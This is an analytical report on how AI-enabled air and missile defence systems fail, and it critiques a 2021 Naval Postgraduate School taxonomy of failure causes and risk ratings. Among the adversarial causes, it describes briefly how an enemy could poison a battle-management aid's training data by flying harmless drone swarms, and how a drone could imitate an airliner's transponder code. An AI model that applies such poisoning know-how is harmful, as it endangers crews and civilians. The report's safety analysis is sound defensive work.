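# Classifying failure modes of AI-enabled air and missile defence systems

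## How an air defence engagement works and how it can fail

Air and missile defence means detecting aircraft, missiles and drones, deciding which are hostile, and stopping those before they reach their targets. An air defence system combines sensors (mostly radars), weapons, a command network and a crew. A battery of the US Army's Patriot system, for example, has a radar, a control station, several launchers and vehicles that supply power. It can engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before diving on a target. Eighteen countries operate Patriot, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computers have done much of the work in such systems for decades because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Armed forces are now adding software trained on data.

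Air defence systems fail when a crew or a computer fires on an airliner or a friendly jet, or when an attacker gets through. Engineers and investigators sort these failures by which step went wrong and why.

### One missile, four functions

An engagement is one complete attempt to stop a target, such as a cruise missile heading for a warship. It runs from first detection to the check on whether the shot worked. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School report, splits an engagement into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment.

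An engagement begins when the ship's radar picks up an echo. Software joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, course and assumed identity. The crew or the software then fills in that identity. At this stage, the radar may miss the missile, or the software may combine two objects into one track or create a track where nothing is flying. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, lists reducing false tracks among the aims of one Patriot upgrade.

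The ship communicates the track to other units, and someone chooses a response. A battle management aid is software that helps a crew judge threats and choose a response, or chooses one itself. It may estimate where the missile will strike and rank the missile against other threats. This step can fail if a communication link breaks, or if a recommendation arrives late and fits the situation as it was half a minute earlier.

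The engage function selects a launcher, sends the command and launches the interceptor (the defending missile). It can fail if the launcher is offline or launches the wrong interceptor.

The next step is kill assessment, in which the crew or the software judges whether the target has been destroyed. If the shot missed, the whole sequence repeats. If either mistakes a miss for a kill, the cruise missile keeps coming and nobody fires at it again. A correct assessment that takes too long has the same result, because no time remains for a second shot.

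### How much time there is

Detection range and speed fix the time for all this. Let *R* be the range at which the radar first detects the missile, *r* the closest distance at which the ship can safely intercept it, *v* the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's. If the equipment needs 8 seconds to react whatever the crew does, the time left for identifying and deciding is

$T = (R - r)/v - r/u - 8$

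The 8 seconds and the interceptor speed of Mach 5 (about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level) come from a hypothetical system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998). The other figures here are invented. If a missile travelling at 0.7 kilometres a second is detected at 28 kilometres and the safe distance is 3.5 kilometres, the missile reaches that distance in 35 seconds. The interceptor needs 2 seconds to get there. Subtracting those 2 seconds and the 8 seconds from the 35 leaves the crew 25 seconds.

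If the detection range falls from 28 to 14 kilometres, the crew has 5 seconds, a fifth of the time, because the fixed delays do not shrink. Allowing for a second shot also leaves less time to order the first. If kill assessment takes 3 seconds, a crew that detects the target at 28 kilometres must order the first shot within about six and a half seconds of detection.

Missiles that skim the sea fly only a few metres up, so they are normally detected at short range. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) warned that they may escape detection until very close to the target. *They both fly low and move fast*, a blog post on hypersonic anti-ship missiles, quotes the US Navy as allowing several minutes against a ballistic trajectory but as little as 10 seconds against a low flier. The 8-second reaction and the 2-second flight would use all 10 seconds.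 This shortage of time is the main argument for automation, and a strong one.

### Guessing who it is

Identifying the object is the hard part of an engagement. A radar echo shows that something is there, but *Radar Recognition Systems*, from a wartime US Navy manual, cautioned that the echo's appearance alone cannot show whether the object is friendly. Crews and computers therefore infer its identity from other evidence.

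The oldest electronic method is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which equipment sends a coded radio question and a correct reply from the aircraft's transponder counts as proof that it is friendly. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), written for the US Congress, explains that an enemy can defeat IFF by jamming the signals, imitating a valid reply, or sending a plausible question so that friendly aircraft give away their positions by answering. Several pilots told the office that over Vietnam they avoided this last danger by switching the equipment off on entering enemy airspace, which also meant they could not answer questions from their own side.

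A missing reply is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the 1993 report, notes that the aircraft may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder is not working.

An aircraft's flight path helps crews identify it. If a radar follows an aircraft from take-off at an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that it is hostile. But the radar may lose it behind a mountain or among other aircraft, and when an echo reappears, its earlier path is unknown. Crews also use what the 1993 report calls "guilt by association", assuming that if one aircraft in a formation is hostile, the rest are too. This usually works, except when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy.

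Speed and altitude can also help identify a target. According to The National Interest's article *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles*, Patriot's software in 2003 compared a target's speed, altitude and transponder signal with enemy profiles and displayed a matching target as hostile. A friendly jet descending towards its base can match an enemy profile if the profile's limits are too wide.

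Radar signatures are less reliable for identifying aircraft than they seem. Spinning fan blades in a jet engine shift the frequency of a radar echo in a characteristic way. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that this identifies the engine, not the aircraft, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine type. Higher-resolution radars can compare an aircraft's shape with a catalogue, but the catalogue must cover every angle because a side view looks nothing like a head-on view. Even identifying the type of aircraft may not show which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France flew the same type of French-made aircraft.

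The obvious remedy is to combine sources, and *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) works out how, using made-up sensor figures. In its example, 40 percent of friendly aircraft and 90 percent of hostile ones fail to answer an IFF query, so a hostile aircraft is 2.25 times as likely to be silent. If nine in ten aircraft are friendly, silence raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile only from 1:9 to 1:4, so four in five silent aircraft are still friendly.

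Likelihood ratios from independent sources of evidence can be multiplied together. Ralston combines IFF with radar signature, visual sighting and reports from a data network. If all four point to an enemy, the combined ratio is 270. He then sets a firing threshold from the penalty for each kind of error and the share of aircraft that are friendly. With his penalties, the threshold is 81, and two of the 54 possible combinations of readings reach it. If 99 percent of the traffic is friendly, the threshold rises to 891. Even unanimous evidence cannot reach that, so the rule with the lowest expected penalty is never to declare anything hostile.

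Ralston acknowledges a problem with the multiplication. A network report may itself be based on an earlier IFF attempt, in which case a crew that treats the report as new evidence counts the same lack of reply twice.

### Two errors and one threshold

A wrongful engagement means firing on a friendly, civilian or harmless object, and a missed threat means failing to detect, identify or stop a hostile one. With the same sensors, lowering the threshold for declaring an object hostile reduces missed threats but increases wrongful engagements. The table applies Ralston's rates to 900 friendly and 100 hostile aircraft, and assumes that the crew fires on every aircraft it declares hostile and on no others.

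| Rule | Hostile aircraft engaged | Missed threats | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Strict threshold, four sources | 13 | 87 | fewer than 1 |
| Lower threshold, four sources | 50 | 50 | about 9 |
| Lower threshold, seven sources | 50 | 50 | about 2 |
| Fire at everything | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The lower threshold stops 37 more attackers than the strict one, but it also leads to the loss of eight or nine more friendly aircraft. Whether that is acceptable cannot be calculated without a judgement about what the attackers carry. Of the changes in the table, only better evidence improves one column without worsening another.

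Armed forces set the threshold through rules of engagement, and *Avoiding Fratricide* explains why these differ. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target, so during hostilities the US Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise. Defenders of a large area with several layers of defence can presume that an aircraft is friendly, because the next layer may stop a hostile one they let pass. In practice the threshold also drifts, even when no machine is at fault. In training exercises, the crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, and gunners who had just come under mock attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

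### Who wrote the rule, and who fires

Patriot's 2003 software was a rule-based system, in which engineers wrote the criteria and the computer applied them. In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a training procedure, and the system learns the criteria from the data. Both kinds of system can misidentify an aircraft. An investigator can then read a written rule and find that its speed limits were too wide, but a trained model may contain no single rule that explains the error. Most documented air defence accidents involve rule-based systems.

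How much the crew controls is separate from whether the system uses rules or a learned model. A rule-based system can fire by itself, as Patriot can in some modes, and a learned model may only advise. It is useful to classify crew control by what happens if the crew does nothing. If the crew must approve each shot ("in the loop"), the system does not fire while they hesitate, and it may miss a threat. If they can only veto ("on the loop"), the system fires unless they stop it in time, so a mistaken identification leads to a wrongful engagement. A veto may offer little protection when the crew has only 5 seconds to decide.

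Cruz and colleagues call a setting semi-automatic both when AI only advises and when it carries out some operations itself under set conditions, so readers can't tell from the label alone which is meant.

### Failure mode, root cause, hazard, accident

One of their scenarios helps define the terms. A warship's battle management aid has learned from swarms of harmless surveillance drones. When a smaller swarm approaches, the software does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack the ship.

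The failure mode, or the way the system fails, is that the aid labels a hostile swarm harmless. The root cause is that the training data contained no hostile swarms. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The hazard is the resulting dangerous situation, in which armed drones are closing on a ship that is not preparing to fire. The accident is the strike itself, which Cruz and colleagues call a mishap, following the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

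Each link can change while the others stay the same. If a lookout spots the drones in time, there is a hazard but no accident. If the enemy flew the harmless swarms on purpose, to train the software to treat swarms as safe, the failure mode is the same but the cause now includes an adversary. Adversarial causes are one of four kinds that Cruz and colleagues distinguish, along with operational, machine-learning and human-interface causes.

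### Where AI is in use

In 2021 the same report stated that air and missile defence did not use AI or machine learning. That is no longer true, but in most public examples from 2026, AI performs tasks related to the firing decision rather than making it.

Some drone systems in Ukraine use AI to help the operator lock on to an aerial target and hold it, according to РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* ("Artificial intelligence helps to destroy Shaheds", the long-range attack drones that Russia launches). Ukraine also uses AI to analyse data on Russian missile attacks (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Its defence ministry wants a single system that recommends decisions to human commanders.

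The US example concerns protecting aircraft from enemy air defences. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate in May 2026 that AI tools turn top-secret intelligence on Iranian threats into a less restricted form and deliver it to cockpits in two to three seconds. Human operators would have needed 20 to 30 minutes. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, quotes Conley as saying that humans are "on the loop". The claim about saved aircraft is Conley's own, and he gave no figures for it.

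The Pentagon is still looking for AI with a more central role in an engagement, a search that Peck (2026) reported in September in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), the request is for software that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts with a stated level of confidence. The alerts must come no more than 5 seconds after new data arrive, and preferably within 2. A 5-second delay is tolerable against a ballistic missile with minutes to fly, but it would use up all the time the crew has in the 14-kilometre example above.

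As of December 2026, no known public investigation has traced an air defence accident to a machine-learning component. Such accidents may still have happened, since militaries keep many findings secret. Mackiewicz (2026), *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists seven cases to show the harm done by automated and AI-assisted targeting. None is an air defence accident, and the paper's attributions of these cases to AI lack independent confirmation.

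Friendly fire still happens. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that four US fighter jets were lost to apparent friendly fire in that conflict. In an earlier case, a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets, and the published investigation pointed to rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025). *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the US military as attributing the loss of an F-16 on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, which identifies a failure mode but not its root cause.

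## The Naval Postgraduate School classification of 2021

Cruz and colleagues divided an engagement into four functions, and causes into four types, in a project they did as master's students in systems engineering at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Two of the five worked for the Missile Defense Agency, two worked for the US Army, and one was a Marine Corps pilot. Their project was part of a larger study sponsored by the US Navy. According to *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), the students' adviser, Bonnie Johnson, drew up a general taxonomy of AI safety risks while student teams took on four narrower subjects.

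The five students wanted to know what might go wrong if crews received battle management aids that use AI. They knew of none in use, so they worked from imagined engagements rather than accidents or test results. They concentrated on aids that advise or assist a crew, and thought that fully automatic aids would raise safety concerns of their own.

### From a model to a list

The team first modelled a generic engagement in Innoslate, a systems-engineering program, and broke each function into smaller steps. Sensing, for instance, became detecting, tracking and identifying. At the kill assessment step, the model draws a hit or a miss at random from a preset probability, and it fires again after every miss until the target is destroyed. It therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a real crew may mistake a miss for a kill.

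The students then wrote down what could go wrong at each step. For each entry, which they called a safety concern, they noted the equipment or people involved and the type of cause that might produce it. Next they wrote three scenarios and used fault trees to find the failure modes in each. Finally, they rated every failure mode for likelihood and impact.

### Four types of cause

The table gives the definitions in the students' own words, next to the names used here.

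| Type | Label in 2021 | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Operational | "Failure of system operation or system to system operation" | Sensor fault, launcher malfunction |
| Machine-learning | AI/ML Programming | "Incorrect/unintended error in AI/ML programming" | Hostile object identified as harmless, inability to process several threats |
| Adversarial | Adversarial Attack | "Direct attack or manipulation by adversary" | Hacking of the command network, insider threat, enemy-induced recognition mistake |
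| Human-interface | Human-Machine Interaction | "Errors with user interaction with the system(s)" | Interface problems, misinterpretation, lack of trust in the AI |

Cruz and colleagues intended the types to record potential causes, but their machine-learning examples describe symptoms, such as a hostile object marked as harmless. A jammed sensor or a crew's misreading can produce the same symptom. Anyone who classified an accident by its resemblance to the example would blame the AI in both cases.

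The term "programming" is also too broad. It covers faulty code, unrepresentative training data, and data that was accurate until the enemy changed tactics, and different people would have to fix each of these. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, reuses the four types and credits the students, but lists root causes such as biased data and mislabelled data separately.

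Failures in older software are even harder to classify, which matters because most documented accidents involve such software. Johnson's talk describes hand-written if-then rules as one kind of AI, so by that usage a bad identification rule written by an engineer is an "AI/ML programming" failure. The students contrast AI with automation that follows preprogrammed rules, so they would presumably call this failure operational.

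The classification's definition of "operational" mentions only systems and the links between them, but the classification also applies the label to an outdated concept of operations, the standing plan for how a crew fights. To cover that example, the category must include procedures as well as equipment.

### Thirty concerns on a grid

The students listed 30 safety concerns. Here are two for each function, with the causes they assigned.

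| Function | Safety concern | Causes assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Failure to detect a threat | Operational, machine-learning |
| Sense | Friendly object mistaken for a threat | Machine-learning, human-interface, adversarial |
| Communicate | Inability to distribute information | Operational |
| Communicate | Mistrust of the AI's recommendation | Machine-learning, human-interface |
| Engage | Wrong interceptor launched | Operational, adversarial, human-interface |
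| Engage | Recommendation not followed | Adversarial |
| Kill assessment | Miss mistaken for a kill | Operational, machine-learning |
| Kill assessment | Unclear procedure for firing again | Machine-learning, human-interface |

The classification lists more than one cause for 24 of the 30 concerns. That is reasonable for a list drawn up before any failures have occurred. A radar may fail to detect a missile because a part broke or because the software filtered out the echo, and a planner should consider both. But if the list gives every plausible cause, omitting one implies that it is implausible. Counting the causes shows where these omissions are.

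| Function | Concerns | Operational | Machine-learning | Human-interface | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Communicate | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Engage | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kill assessment | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 5 |

(The students' text gives seven sensing concerns, but their list has nine.)

The two zeros are hard to defend. The students' first example of an adversarial attack is hacking the command network, and its most obvious effect is that units can't share information. The students list that concern under the communicate function and name the command network as the system involved, but code it as operational only. An intruder could also delay the message that a shot has missed, which is one of the kill assessment concerns.

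The students had thought of such attacks. They mention an enemy cutting an aid's communication line when discussing the sensing concerns, and a separate list of ten hazards common to all computer systems includes network attack. But nothing in the grid would prompt an engineer planning tests of the communicate function to test it against an enemy.

The entry for a recommendation that nobody follows has the opposite fault. It lists only an adversarial cause and notes that the failure may point to an insider threat. An insider might ignore the aid on purpose, but a loyal officer might also ignore it after seeing something on another screen or misreading the display. The students allow for this under the communicate function, where they attribute mistrust of a recommendation to machine learning and the human interface. The same act by the same officer is therefore classed as an attack once the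 engagement moves on to choosing a launcher. In an investigation, that difference could decide whether someone faces a criminal charge.

Wrongful engagement also gets little attention. One concern of the 30 mentions mistaking a friendly object for a threat, and none mentions civilian aircraft.

### A crew that distrusts the AI's advice

In the first scenario, an intercontinental ballistic missile, probably carrying a nuclear warhead, is flying towards the United States. Commanders work out a response from their concept of operations, and an AI in the command network works out its own from the same information. If the two responses differ, the crew has to choose between them while the missile is still in flight.

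Cruz and colleagues analysed this with a fault tree. To build one, an analyst starts from the accident, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* covers the method, including the probability theory needed to quantify a tree.

The accident at the top of the students' tree is the missile reaching its target. Beneath it are four hazards:

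- The defenders respond too late.
- They choose an ineffective countermeasure.
- They select the wrong object to shoot at.
- The interceptor arrives in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

Each hazard has one branch for failures by the crew and another for failures by the AI.

One possible failure is intercepting the wrong object. A long-range missile's warhead may travel among spent rocket parts, debris and decoys, and the defenders must pick it out. The students list an outdated concept of operations and limited training on the crew's branch, and a miscalculated point of impact and a failure to detect a subsystem error on the AI's branch. For example, if one of the radars develops a fault that the AI does not detect, the AI relies on the faulty readings and selects a piece of debris. The interceptor then hits the debris, and the warhead gets through.

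The path from accident to failure mode ends at the undetected error and does not explain why the AI missed it. Its training may have included no faulty readings, or someone may have switched off a check. The students classify this failure mode as operational only, which fits the broken radar better than the software that failed to detect the error.

The tree has 15 endpoints but 13 different failure modes, because two of the modes each appear under two hazards. None of the 13 is distrust, although the students named the scenario after the crew's "trust deficit". The closest modes are conflicting recommendations and a decision delayed by the conflict.

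Distrust is a failure only if the AI is right. If the AI has selected a piece of debris as a target, a sceptical crew is the last safeguard. The students discuss excessive trust, citing the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988 with no machine learning involved. But none of their 30 concerns or 29 failure modes is a crew that believes its equipment too readily. Johnson's talk includes operators who trust an AI too much, so the larger study covers this problem even though the students' lists omit it.

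### A ship that ignores a hostile swarm

In the second scenario, the warship's aid has learned from harmless drone swarms and fails to recognise a hostile one. The students trace the successful attack to two possible hazards. The aid either misidentifies the swarm or identifies it correctly but recommends an ineffective response. The nine failure modes that lead to these hazards include faulty base algorithms, outdated data on enemy tactics, and "meaningless patterns", which are regularities the AI has learned from the data that are unrelated to hostility.

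If the enemy flew the harmless swarms on purpose to train the AI, that would be a form of data poisoning, which researchers have tested on recognition models. The students describe this tactic twice, and it is the most interesting adversarial failure in their project, but it has no entry of its own among the nine failure modes.

The classification codes two of its 29 failure modes as adversarial, each alongside machine learning. One is a leak of training data to the enemy, which could plausibly be espionage. The other is outdated data on enemy forces, which is not in itself an enemy attack. The explanation accompanying its risk rating mentions only the need for regular updates, and outdated data on enemy tactics is coded as machine learning alone, so only the leak is convincing as an adversarial entry.

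The ship scenario has a second fault tree for the reverse error, firing on harmless drones. Cruz and colleagues write that this "may not pose an inherent safety concern", and worry mainly that it could provoke retaliation. But the safety standard they cite, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, including damage to property. Shooting down a harmless aircraft by mistake clearly fits that definition, and fits it better than a successful enemy strike, because the enemy intends the damage.

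This is a serious weakness in a classification for air defence. Misidentifying a surveillance drone may lead only to a financial loss and a diplomatic protest. The same error with an airliner would kill everyone on board, and nothing in the scenario suggests that the software would fail differently.

### Two aids that disagree

The third scenario takes place at an airfield on a forward base. A Patriot battery protects the airfield, and THAAD, a system for stopping ballistic missiles, covers the wider base and a nearby city. Enemy bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the local sensors. Early-warning radars elsewhere detect the threat, and a strategic AI, which plans for the whole region, sends the local aid an order to counter the bombers. The local aid rejects the order and targets the cruise missiles instead.

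This can happen even when both aids are working properly. Stopping the bombers may prevent the next attack, and stopping the missiles may save the airfield from this one. The students call the problem "bias" and relate it to research on how learning algorithms choose between small and large decision trees. It looks more like the disagreements about priorities that headquarters and local commanders have without any software. The AI adds speed and the possibility that nobody has decided in advance which aid prevails.

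This scenario has seven failure modes, including a strategic AI that cannot process disagreement, the lack of a procedure for handling disagreement, and a local response that nobody reports to the strategic level. Distrust of the AI's recommendation appears by name.

The coding is least reliable here. For three of the seven failures, Cruz and colleagues say in almost the same words that nobody had programmed the system to understand disagreement from other systems. Yet they code the strategic AI's inability to process disagreement as operational, its poor assignment of forces as machine-learning, and the local command's choice of ineffective forces as both operational and human-interface. If one explanation can lead to three different codes, another analyst is unlikely to reproduce the results. The usual check is to have two people code the list separately and compare their answers, but Cruz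 and colleagues don't report one.

### Counting the 29 failure modes

A table near the end of the students' analysis brings the scenarios together. Counting its entries gives these totals.

| Scenario | Failure modes | Operational | Machine-learning | Human-interface | Adversarial | More than one code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 13 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Ship and drones | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
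| Airfield | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 29 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 14 |

The codes add up to 44 because 13 failure modes have two codes and one has three. The one with three is a crew's delay in deciding between conflicting recommendations, which the students attribute to every cause except an enemy. The crew's failure to make a time-critical decision is the only failure mode coded purely as a human-interface failure.

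Cruz and colleagues conclude that operational and machine-learning failures were the most common types, but the counts reflect only how many failures of each type the students thought of. Eight of the 15 machine-learning codes come from the ship scenario, which the students wrote to explore bad training data. A fourth scenario about a cyberattack would have raised the count of adversarial failures without any change in real air defence.

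Even as a count of ideas, the order of the two leading types depends on how a few failure modes are coded. Seven failure modes are coded only as operational. In five of these, an AI does something late or not at all, such as failing to give a timely recommendation. In the earlier grid, a delayed AI recommendation is coded as both operational and machine-learning. Coding these five the same way would raise the machine-learning total from 15 to 20, one more than the operational total.

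Sorting the failure modes by function works even less well than sorting them by cause. All 29 fall under the communicate function, most of them under that function alone. This is probably because the students include developing and choosing a course of action in that function, so any aid that gives advice falls under it. They instead take the result as evidence that communication is vital. Separating the transmission of information from the decision would make the category more useful, since a broken radio link and a bad choice of target have little in common.

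The students hardly examine kill assessment in the scenarios. The combined table links five failure modes to it, but the separate tables for the three scenarios link none, and the students do not explain the difference.

A cause category is more useful if it points to a particular remedy, and the scheme's categories do this poorly. The scenarios contain 31 rated entries, counting repeats, and "programming" is among the recommended remedies for 18 of them. These include a local commander's distrust of the AI and a response that nobody communicated. Better software might help with both, but the human-interface code suggests looking first at training, displays and the crew's experience of the aid.

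### Risk scores by judgement

The students rated each failure mode on two five-step scales, likelihood from low to high and impact from negligible to critical. The two ratings together give a risk of Low, Moderate or High. The students took this method from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guide by the US standards agency NIST to managing security and privacy risks. The method is therefore better suited to assessing a hacked network than a mistaken identification.

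Cruz and colleagues call the risks "unquantifiable" because the study is hypothetical, and say that they based the scores on their own experience. This is a legitimate way to begin. Under MIL-STD-882E, numerical data on how often a hazard occurs is preferable, but verbal descriptions are acceptable where no such data exists. The scores are still opinions about hypothetical equipment and should not be read as measured failure rates.

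They also contradict one another in several places.

| Risk | One rating | Another rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no timely recommendation (missile) | Low, in the discussion and the list of low risks | High, in the list of high risks |
| AI mishandles a misfire (missile) | High, in the discussion | Moderate, in two summary tables |
| Strategic advice updated too late (airfield) | Moderate, in the discussion | Low, in the scenario's summary |
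| Severity of the trust deficit | 4, in the conclusions | 2, in the final risk chart |
| Severity of poor training data | 4, in the conclusions | 3, in the final risk chart |
| Likelihood of conflict between aids | Low, early in the conclusions | Medium-high, later in the conclusions |

Some of these look like clerical errors. In the discussion, the missing timely recommendation is one of the two lowest risks in the scenario, so its place among the high risks is probably a mistake. The misfire has a medium-high likelihood and a critical impact in the discussion. Conflicting recommendations have the same levels and are rated High throughout, so the misfire was probably meant to be High too. In the final chart, the three main risks have severities of 2, 3 and 4. In the text, those are their probabilities and all three severities are 4, so someone may have swapped the axes.

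The inconsistent ratings of the trust deficit are harder to explain. In the detailed analysis, conflicting recommendations have a medium-high likelihood and a critical impact. The conclusions first give conflicting guidance a medium likelihood and a minor impact, then give the trust deficit a medium-low probability and severe consequences. A programme manager could cite these ratings to justify treating the problem as either urgent or trivial.

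A deeper problem is that the likelihood ratings measure different things. The students give an ineffective recommendation on the ship a high likelihood because the AI in the scenario lacked the right data, so the rating measures the likelihood of failure once the cause is present. They give an outdated concept of operations a low likelihood because the Pentagon requires annual updates, which assumes that people follow the requirement. Comparing the two ratings is therefore little help in judging which failure is more likely. The rating for user error has a similar flaw. The students rate its impact as minor because the AI will be making the recommendations, but much of their project is about recommendations that are wrong.

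The students then averaged the ratings in each scenario to get an overall risk of Moderate for the missile and High for both the ship and the airfield. They do not show the arithmetic, but if Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the ratings in the discussion average about 2.1 for the missile, 2.2 for the ship and 2.6 for the airfield. The missile and ship averages are so close that they give little support for putting the two scenarios in different classes.

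Averaging is also the wrong operation if any one of the failures is enough to cause the accident. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 15 endpoints in the missile tree has an independent 1 percent chance of occurring in an engagement. The chance that at least one occurs is

$P = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^{15} \approx 0.14$

or about 14 percent, while the average remains 1 percent. Adding another unlikely failure to the tree raises the chance of an accident, but it can lower the average rating.

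The ratings would also look different under MIL-STD-882E. The Department of Defense requires programmes that apply the standard to use its severity categories unless they have formal approval for alternatives. Any mishap that could cause a death belongs in the most severe category, and its risk cannot be rated below Medium unless the hazard has been eliminated. If a nuclear strike on an American city counts as a mishap, no failure that could let the missile through would qualify as Low, but the students give four of the 15 that rating.

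They recommended numerical risk analysis once developers build such aids. Johnson and colleagues also called for analysing the same scenarios further and repeating that analysis throughout the design and use of any future system.

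## Classifying by root cause and by human-machine interaction

The students' machine-learning category mixes symptoms with causes. Johnson's taxonomy lists failure modes and root causes separately and sorts the causes by whether they arise before or after a system enters service.

### Johnson's two lists

A project poster by Johnson and colleagues puts the failure modes into three groups:

- **Faulty recommendations:** the AI's outputs are biased, skewed or uncertain.
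- **Problems between crew and machine:** operators trust the AI too little or too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors.
- **Attack:** an adversary takes control of the system, corrupts its outputs, shuts it down or gains access to its information.

*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) gives the fullest version of the list of root causes, with 31 causes of eight types. The table covers the main ones, with hypothetical examples from air defence.

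| Arises | Root cause | Air defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Before service | Unrepresentative training data | A model trained on flights over open sea now guards a city with an airport |
| Before service | No rare examples | The data contain no airliner descending steeply with a dead transponder |
| Before service | Mislabelled data | A friendly jet played the enemy in an exercise, and its tracks kept the label "hostile" |
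| Before service | Poor validation | The test tracks come from the same flights as the training tracks, so the model scores too well |
| Before service | Underfitting (the model is too simple for the task) | A model that uses only speed and altitude confuses business jets with bombers |
| Before service | Wrong cost function (the penalties used in training) | Training penalises a missed drone as heavily as a downed airliner |
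| In service | Errors in incoming data | A misaligned radar reports every aircraft 600 metres too low |
| In service | Operational complexity | Sixty drones arrive at once, and the aid ranks them too slowly |
| In service | Lack of explainability | The aid gives no reason for a "hostile" label, and the crew waits for one |
| In service | Operator error | An operator enters the wrong coordinates for a friendly flight corridor |
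| In service | Adversarial attack | An enemy drone transmits an airliner's transponder code |

Overfitting is harder to place in time because it arises in training but may only become visible in service. An overfitted model has learned its training data too closely, including details such as the quirks of one radar, and performs badly on new data.

Rare examples are especially hard to obtain in this field. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, points out that military data may be classified, may never have been saved, or may require a fleet exercise to collect. More funding cannot provide recordings of a missile that the enemy has never flown.

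The division between before and after also fails when a system receives updates. In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, a ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download is incomplete, the checksums that should reveal this are misplaced, and the crew believes the update worked. The data were sound when sent from shore, so checking them there would not have helped.

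Attacks cause a similar problem. Johnson lists them among the causes that arise in service, but also warns that hackers can poison a system's data during development. An analyst could record such a case as corrupted training data without asking who corrupted it.

Separating symptoms from causes works well for faulty recommendations but less well for human behaviour, because the taxonomy treats overreliance as both a failure mode and a root cause. If a crew accepts a wrong label because they trust the system too much, an investigator using the taxonomy can give overreliance as the cause of overreliance. A better explanation might be that an instructor presented the aid as infallible, or that every label had been right for months.

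The list is also difficult to use because it is long. Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by "at least 15" weapon functions and get 465 combinations for the US Navy's weapon-safety office to assess. Their table has 13 functions, which would give 403. Even the four functions of an air defence engagement give 124 combinations, and the taxonomy does not indicate which to examine first.

### Four kinds of safeguard

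Johnson also proposes four kinds of safeguard, following *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), which adapted them from general engineering.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when engineers fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. For machine learning, this means using models that people can read and dropping inputs that have no causal link to the answer. If every harmless swarm in the training data flew by day, someone reading the model might see that it treats daylight as a sign of harmlessness. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that such models may score worse on standard tests. They reject explanations generated afterwards for unreadable models, because these explanations are not the rules the models use.

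**Safety reserves** allow for conditions worse than expected. A mechanical part that can carry twice its design load has a safety factor of 2. Varshney and Alemzadeh's equivalent uses *θ* for the unknown conditions, *R(h, θ)* for the expected cost of model *h*'s errors in those conditions, and *R\*(θ)* for the cost if designers had known the conditions and chosen the best model for them. They choose the model that minimises

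$\max_{\theta} \dfrac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$

Suppose a ship spends 95 percent of its time on quiet patrol and 5 percent under air attack. Model A's errors produce a loss of 2 units on patrol and 12 under attack, while Model B's produce 3 and 6. The lowest possible losses are 2 and 4. Model A has the lower average loss, 2.5 against 3.15, so ordinary training would favour it. But under attack its loss is 3 times the lowest possible, while Model B's never exceeds 1.5 times the lowest possible in either condition, so the safety reserve favours Model B.

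Johnson's version of this safeguard is to validate the training data and allow enough time and resources for training. Both are sensible, but neither provides a safety margin, because a model trained on carefully checked data from the expected war may still fail in a different one.

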